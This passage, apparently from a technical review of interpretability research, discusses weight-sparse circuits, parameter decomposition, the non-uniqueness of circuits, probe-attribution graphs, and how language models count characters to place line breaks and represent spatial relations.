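At a fixed total size, models with more zero weights have smaller circuits but make worse predictions. Increasing the total size improves both, but Gao and colleagues could not yet keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and don't expect them to match the best systems. As an alternative, they trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with learned maps between the two sets of activations, but these results are preliminary.

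A replication from February 2026, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits but found problems with the search for them, though not with sparse training itself. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that predicted "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one with more than 95% accuracy, even though the model had never learned this rule. The real task of predicting "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes. Some nodes also had different meanings in the circuit and in the full model. In another task, many of the circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on a type of sentence missing from the search data, while the full model gave it 81% on average. The replication set removed nodes to zero rather than to their average, which may have made these problems worse.

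Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, did not choose tasks in advance. They set a single MLP weight to zero, recorded the positions where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short program that identifies those positions. The program passes if restoring the weight only at the positions it identifies recovers at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovers at most 25%. The program may identify no more than half of all positions.

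| Model | Nonzero weights that pass on the original text | Pass reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, ordinary | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Testing on new text is necessary because almost all the apparent successes in the ordinary models disappear on it. The sparse models still do better than the ordinary ones when compared on weights with similar effects on the loss. A description that passes the test identifies when a weight matters, but not what it computes.

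### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition looks for readable parts in a model that has already finished training, without building a substitute for it. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes the aim as finding simple components that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible in use on any input. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as

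$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^{T} + \Delta$$

Each subcomponent reads the direction $V_c$ and writes the direction $U_c$, and $\Delta$ is a small remainder. There can be more subcomponents than dimensions, which allows for superposition. A researcher could compare a probe direction with $V_c$ or $U_c$, just as they could compare it with a neuron's weights.

A second network estimates the importance $g_c$ of each subcomponent at each position, from 0 to 1. The test multiplies each subcomponent by some number between $g_c$ and 1, so it can weaken the unimportant ones in any combination but has to leave the important ones alone. The predictions should stay the same. Averaged over positions, the training objective is roughly

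$$\mathcal{L} = \beta_1 D_{\text{adv}} + \beta_2 D_{\text{rand}} + \beta_3 \sum_c g_c^{\,p} + \beta_4 \sum_c g_c^{\,p} \log_2(1 + n_c) + \beta_5 \|\Delta\|^2$$

$D_{\text{adv}}$ measures how much the predictions change when an optimiser searches for the most damaging combination of subcomponents, and $D_{\text{rand}}$ measures the change when the combination is random. The next term favours using few subcomponents. The term with $n_c$, the frequency with which a subcomponent is used, favours splitting subcomponents that do several jobs.

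Testing all combinations matters because effects can cancel out. If one subcomponent adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a test that removed all "unimportant" parts at once would miss them. Removing only one reveals its effect. The requirement also rules out a decomposition that memorises a separate component for each training text, because partly active components from other texts would spoil the output. A comment on the sparse-circuit replication recommends the same kind of test for pruned circuits.

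Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model except its embedding and unembedding. Earlier work had applied the random version of the method to a single layer of GPT-2 Small. The new decomposition has about 10,000 active subcomponents, of which the model needs an average of 205 at each position. Allowing the method up to eight times as many subcomponents barely changed how many it used, whereas the number of active transcoder features grew roughly in proportion to the number available.

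The subcomponents can also span several attention heads. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent together direct attention to recent tokens in several heads, and removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced that attention. This suggests that a single head, like a single neuron, is sometimes the wrong unit to analyze.

Keeping only the subcomponents with nonzero importance raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, about the same as the original model's loss 12% of the way through training. The decomposition also withstands only a limited search for damaging combinations. The divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 optimisation steps but 25.3 after 160. Small circuits are especially fragile. A circuit of 14 subcomponents correctly predicted a closing angle bracket but failed completely once the optimiser could partly restore the other subcomponents.

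As a practical test, the researchers changed what one subcomponent writes so that the model would complete emoticons with a surprised face. The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even readable parts may not lead to a single explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to check every candidate. One computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. There is more than one way to break XOR down into simpler steps:

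$$(A \lor B) \land \lnot(A \land B) \qquad \text{or} \qquad (A \land \lnot B) \lor (\lnot A \land B)$$

The researchers found many circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and several consistent interpretations of the same circuit. Two different algorithms also passed the test that Sutter and colleagues studied, which involves swapping internal values between inputs. Both passed perfectly in the same network, each in several places, so the test did not single out one interpretation.

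A related problem in language models is that separate sets of neurons can each change the same answer. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave three small models two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* that leads through Simba to the answer Scar. For each question, he selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone. This made the models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while random neurons never did. He then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This was more common when the model was less confident, though Yavuz chose the confidence cut-off after seeing some of the results.

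Two separate groups of neurons that can each change an answer may be redundant parts of one model, and a complete explanation would include both. But at most one of two incompatible algorithms can describe how a network works.

One reply Méloux and colleagues consider is to give up on uniqueness and accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour or lets people control it. That is enough for some purposes. If every acceptable circuit reads the model's internal board, we can claim that the model uses the board without choosing one circuit. But alternative circuits are not always interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and obtained circuits that differed in function as well as structure.

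Another reply is to combine several kinds of test or make each one stricter. Yavuz shows why the choice of test matters. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced one model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, but replacing their values with those from questions about other capitals had almost no effect. The model needed the neurons' nearly constant output, but Yavuz found no sign that they carried information about the particular city. Bushnaq and colleagues set a stricter test, requiring that every combination of removals leave the output unchanged. This excludes many false decompositions, but the result depends on how the objective weighs simplicity against accuracy, and they are not confident that their measure of simplicity is the best one.

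## Finding the components that produce a probe's signal in language models

A language model may recognise something about a text without showing it in the next word it predicts. For example, if a prompt describes a harassment report, quotes an abusive message and continues with "The platform", the model may predict the harmless word "removed". An attribution graph for that word explains the prediction but may not show how the model recognised the abuse. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) therefore builds attribution graphs that explain a probe's score instead of a token's logit.

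### From the score back to the input

Tracing a probe's score works as in other attribution graphs, except that the probe direction $p$ takes the place of the output token. If a head carries the output of a transcoder feature from word $j$ to the last word $t$, where the probe reads, the feature adds

$$z\, A_{tj}\; p^{T} W_O W_V\, f_{\text{dec}}$$

to the score, where $z$ is the feature's activation and $f_{\text{dec}}$ the vector it writes.

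Many paths run through several heads. To sum them, the researchers run the model once and fix its attention patterns, rescaling factors and MLP nonlinearities at their recorded values. The computation is then linear, so a single matrix $J$ describes how a change in an early layer reaches the probe, and the feature's total contribution is $z\, p^{T} J f_{\text{dec}}$. They repeat the calculation with each important feature as the new target and keep the features that together explain 80% of the effect. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what a head carried but not why it attended to a particular word.

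Palit and colleagues studied probes for toxicity, sentiment, truthfulness and reasoning (whether a question needs several steps or the recall of one fact). Each probe's direction is the average activation for one class minus the average for the other, so the probe can do little computation of its own. For each concept, they chose the layer where the probe's score rises most steeply, since later layers may only carry the information forward. At these layers of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the probes were 80% to 90% accurate.

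### Removing features from the two graphs

For 50 prompts per concept, the researchers built one graph for the probe's score and one for the most likely next token. They then removed the features found only in the probe's graph, only in the token's graph, or in both. The table gives the average score after each removal and, in brackets, the share of prompts in which the top token changed:

| Concept | Original score | Probe-only features removed | Token-only features removed | Shared features removed |
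|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |

For toxicity, removing about 190 probe-only features cut the probe's score by 60% without changing any top token, while removing about 347 token-only features changed the top token every time but barely changed the score. These effects were less separate for truthfulness, where removing the probe-only features lowered the score by only 29% and still changed a quarter of the top tokens. The reasoning probe gave every test prompt a negative score, so weakening its signal raises the score towards zero.

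Between 46% and 60% of the features in each probe's graph also appear in the token's graph, so Palit and colleagues go too far when they conclude that representing a concept and generating a token involve "causally non-overlapping circuits". For toxicity, removing the shared features lowered the score more than removing the probe-only features did.

Part of the separation also follows from how the researchers formed the groups. Probe-only features are those that the linear estimate ranks as unimportant for the token, so removing one should rarely change the token. Similarly, features enter the probe's graph because they affect its score, and any direction in the residual stream, even a random one, has such a graph. The ablations therefore confirm that the estimates are fairly accurate, but they cannot show that a direction represents toxicity.

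These results support two narrower conclusions. First, the model computes the signal that the probe measures, in the sense that particular features produce it and the probe's score falls without them. Second, the next token doesn't depend on that signal in these tests, at least for toxicity and sentiment. If the last layers used the sentiment direction to choose the next token, pushing the score from 28.3 to −12.1 should have changed some predictions. A more direct test would remove the probe direction from the residual stream and leave every feature in place.

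The results for Llama-3.2-1B, a smaller model, are less consistent. Removing the probe-only features lowered the toxicity score from 0.43 to −0.10 without changing any tokens, but removing the shared features raised it to 0.67. The sentiment score moved from −0.47 to 2.40, a change six times the size of the original score. The truthfulness probe was right only 55.2% of the time, barely better than guessing. Its graph had about 11 probe-only features, and removing them had no effect, as expected if there was hardly any signal to trace.

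### What the features respond to

A probe's graph can show what the probe detects. Two features in the first layer supply much of the toxicity signal. One fires on insults to a person's intelligence and the other on expletives and slurs, and each occurs in about half of the prompts. Palit and colleagues chose a dataset that pairs each toxic sentence with a polite version on the same topic, so that the probe could not rely on topical keywords, but it can still rely on slurs because the polite versions lack them. A list of offensive words might identify toxic sentences nearly as well as the probe, in which case toxicity would fail Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's test for whether the model computed a property.

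The other probes have similar problems. The probe for reasoning versus recall may partly detect the format of the questions, since the two kinds come from different datasets. One feature that fires on comparisons such as "formal or casual" appears in the graphs of 71 reasoning questions but no recall questions. The most informative sentiment feature responds equally to positive and negative film reviews. For truthfulness, a feature for place names is one of the main signs of a false statement, probably because many of the false statements put cities in the wrong country.

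Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested word associations alone by replacing language models' activations with static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that occur near it. Averaged over each sentence, these embeddings separated descriptions of pain from matched controls with a score of 0.85 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The activations of 25 language models scored 0.91 to 1.00. A similar baseline for the four concepts would show how much of each probe's signal requires more than the words themselves.

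### Predicting accuracy from the shape of a graph

Palit and colleagues also tested whether a graph's structure predicts its probe's accuracy. They described each graph with 35 numbers, such as how densely its features connect and how much a few of them dominate, and averaged these over 100 prompts for every concept and layer. A statistical model trained on some combinations of concept and layer predicted probe accuracy on the others with a rank correlation of 0.91 and an $R^2$ of 0.84. Using each layer's average accuracy as the prediction gave a rank correlation of only 0.08. In layers where probes were accurate, a few strongly active features tended to dominate.

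The figure of 0.91 probably overstates how well the method works. Graphs at neighbouring layers share about 90% of their features from the middle of the network onwards, so a layer held out for testing often had a near-copy in the training data. Holding out a whole concept avoids this, and the rank correlation was still 0.93 to 0.95 for sentiment and reasoning. But in Llama-3.2-1B, it ranged from −0.74 to 0.48 for held-out concepts. The researchers suggest that graph structure could replace probes as a sign of how well a layer encodes a concept, but each graph starts from a probe direction, and finding that direction requires labelled examples.

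### Fairer tests of use

The most likely next token is a narrow measure of whether a model uses information. Even if removing the features changed the token in 5% of prompts, a sample of 50 would show no change about 8% of the time. The top token can also stay the same while its probability falls from 60% to 40%. Comparing the whole distribution before and after the removal would detect such shifts:

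$$D(P \,\|\, P') = \sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{P'(t)}$$

Later tokens matter more because training rewards a model for predicting everything that follows, and heads at later positions can read what the model stored earlier. The abusive quote may be irrelevant to predicting "removed" but important a few words later, when the text gives the reason for the removal. One could test this by removing the toxicity features throughout the prompt and measuring the loss, in a fixed continuation, on the words that depend on the quote.

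Another option is a task that requires the concept, such as asking whether the quoted message is abusive. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for cause and effect. It pairs the question of whether one thing causes another with the reverse question, and compares a linear probe with the model's yes-or-no answer from the same run. It concludes that models can encode the causal direction without expressing it in their answers. A wrong answer to a direct question is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information, though it does show that the information did not reach that answer.

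One can also search ordinary text for predictions that depend on a component. Gurnee and Tegmark did this in 2023 with "space neurons", whose weights matched their probes for latitude and longitude. They set one neuron at a time to zero in Llama-2-7B and looked for the positions in Wikipedia articles where the loss rose most. For one neuron, these were mainly in descriptions of climate. For another, they included the word "Europe" after "one of the tallest active volcanoes in", where the loss rose by 1.97, cutting the word's probability to about a seventh of what it had been. Because this method picks out only the largest increases, it doesn't measure how often a neuron matters.

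The examples are at least as consistent with a neuron that recognises regions as with one that encodes coordinates. Barenholtz reanalysed the same places and found that the probes mostly recover which country a place is in. Removing everything in Llama-2-7B's activations that a country label could predict reduced the $R^2$ for coordinates from 0.88 to at most 0.01. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was only 0.35. Gurnee and Tegmark had found that probes trained without a country still placed it in roughly the right direction, though not at the right distance. But when Barenholtz left out whole continents, the predictions were worse than guessing the average location. He doesn't extend these conclusions to the neurons, but a simple test would be to check whether a space neuron's activity follows latitude within a single country.

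### Counting characters before a line break

Line breaks allow a much clearer test of whether a model uses the probed quantity, because one particular token, the newline, depends on it. Many texts have lines of limited width. To continue them correctly, a model has to know how many characters the current line contains, how many fit, and how long the next word is, but the tokens it receives don't come with their lengths. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published in October 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, solves this problem.

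In the main example, lines have at most 50 characters, and the current line has 42 and ends with "also called". If the chemical element to be named is tin, the word and the space before it bring the line to 46 characters, so the model writes "tin". "Aluminum" would bring the line to 51, so the model starts a new line.

A linear probe predicts the character count from the residual stream after an early layer with an $R^2$ of 0.985, even though the model does not store the count along one direction. The average activations for each count from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. A curve can keep neighbouring counts apart without the very long vectors needed to fit 150 distinguishable values along a single line.

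The curve also makes it possible to compare two numbers. The token that ends a line stores that line's width, and the latest token stores the current count. In a simplified picture, each number is an angle on a circle, with count $i$ at angle $\omega i$ and width $k$ at angle $\omega k$. If a head's QK matrix lines up the two circles and rotates one of them by $\omega \epsilon$, the attention score is proportional to

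$$\cos\big(\omega\,(k - i - \epsilon)\big)$$

The score is highest when exactly $\epsilon$ characters remain, whatever the line width. If the model stored each number along a single direction, the score would depend on the product $i \cdot k$, which does not peak at any particular difference between $i$ and $k$.

To check this in the weights, the researchers trained 150 probes for the count and 150 for the line width, then passed both sets of directions through the query and key matrices. In the residual stream, the directions for equal numbers matched best, with a cosine of at most about 0.25. After the directions passed through the matrices of a "boundary head", the cosine was close to 1, and each count matched a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no pattern. The boundary head therefore attends to the end of the previous line when the current line is nearly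 full.

Several boundary heads with different offsets together determine the number of remaining characters more precisely than one head, whose output is similar for 5 and for 17. Near the end of the network, this number and the length of the next word lie in almost orthogonal subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary predicted line breaks with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

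The researchers also found the heads that write the count. The combined output of five first-layer heads already predicts it with an $R^2$ of 0.93. One of these heads attends to the last line break for about four tokens, during which it writes towards counts of 5 to 20. Once it stops attending to the break, the line must have about eight tokens, so the head writes towards 40 and then corrects this based on whether recent tokens are short or long. The researchers found these rules by multiplying the average embeddings for each token length by the head's OV matrix and comparing the result with the probe directions.

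Causal tests support the account. Removing the count's subspace in an early layer greatly increased the loss when the next token was a line break but had little effect otherwise. In the aluminum example, the researchers replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the averages for other counts. Changing only the six-dimensional subspace was enough to control whether the model broke the line. The same kind of edit worked for the number of remaining characters.

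These edits change the heads' inputs and outputs, while another experiment interfered with their attention. Some counting heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@", which marks positions in files that list changes to code. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length drew these heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction of a new one. Most of the 180 two-character strings the researchers tried had only a moderate effect, and strings that drew away more attention tended to disrupt the prediction more.

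The team had first tried to understand the task with probes and patching alone and made little progress. They had trained probes for a mixture of count and line width, and hadn't expected the model to store the width only at line breaks. They worked out which quantities to look for from features learned without labels. The Othello researchers faced a similar problem before they replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours".

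A model can arrange its counts along a cleaner curve and still perform worse. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compares a model fine-tuned to break lines with one fine-tuned to arrange its counts along an ideal helix. Over counts from 20 to 300, the second model matched the helix better ($R^2$ of 0.34, against 0.19), but it missed the correct position by 7.3 characters on average, compared with 4.6 for the first.

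### Left, right and near

Researchers have traced spatial relations in language models less completely. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) notes that studies of models' internal mechanisms have rarely dealt with spatial reasoning. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.2-3B sentences such as "The cup is above the table" and found that linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly. The relations also seemed to combine, since in a space of a few dimensions, the sum of the vectors for "above" and "right" had a cosine of 0.99 with the vector for "diagonally above and to the right". The cosine was only 0.39 in the full activation space, and high cosines are easier to get with fewer dimensions.

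To test whether the model uses these directions, Tehenan and colleagues added one of them at the last token and asked the model where the object was. Out of 100 trials per direction, the answer matched the added direction in all 100 for "above", "below" and "left", 79 for "right", 62 for "in front" and only 5 for "behind". But a vector that only promotes the word "left" would also produce the answer "left". A more informative test would ask about a consequence of the edit, such as which object is lower after adding the "above" direction.

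*Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) studies three open models that judge the relative positions of objects in images. It uses simple scenes of two or three objects to estimate a "role direction", which apparently distinguishes the object being asked about from the one it is compared with. Adding this direction made the models' answers to paired questions more consistent, and it also worked on natural images without retraining. The study traced only correct judgements to parts of the models, so it doesn't identify the components responsible for individual errors.

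*Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching* (De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts that place a British town "near" a city with prompts that give a distance, such as "two hundred miles". The researchers copied MLP outputs from the first kind of prompt into the second in Gemma 2 2B and measured how far this moved the whole next-token distribution towards the one for "near". The effect was strong in the early layers at the last word of the number, such as "hundred", and became more diffuse at "miles from". It was generally larger for longer distances. The researchers call these results preliminary. "Near" is also a single token while each distance takes several, so the copied activations don't correspond word for word. Each patch covers five layers, so it can't identify the individual neurons involved.
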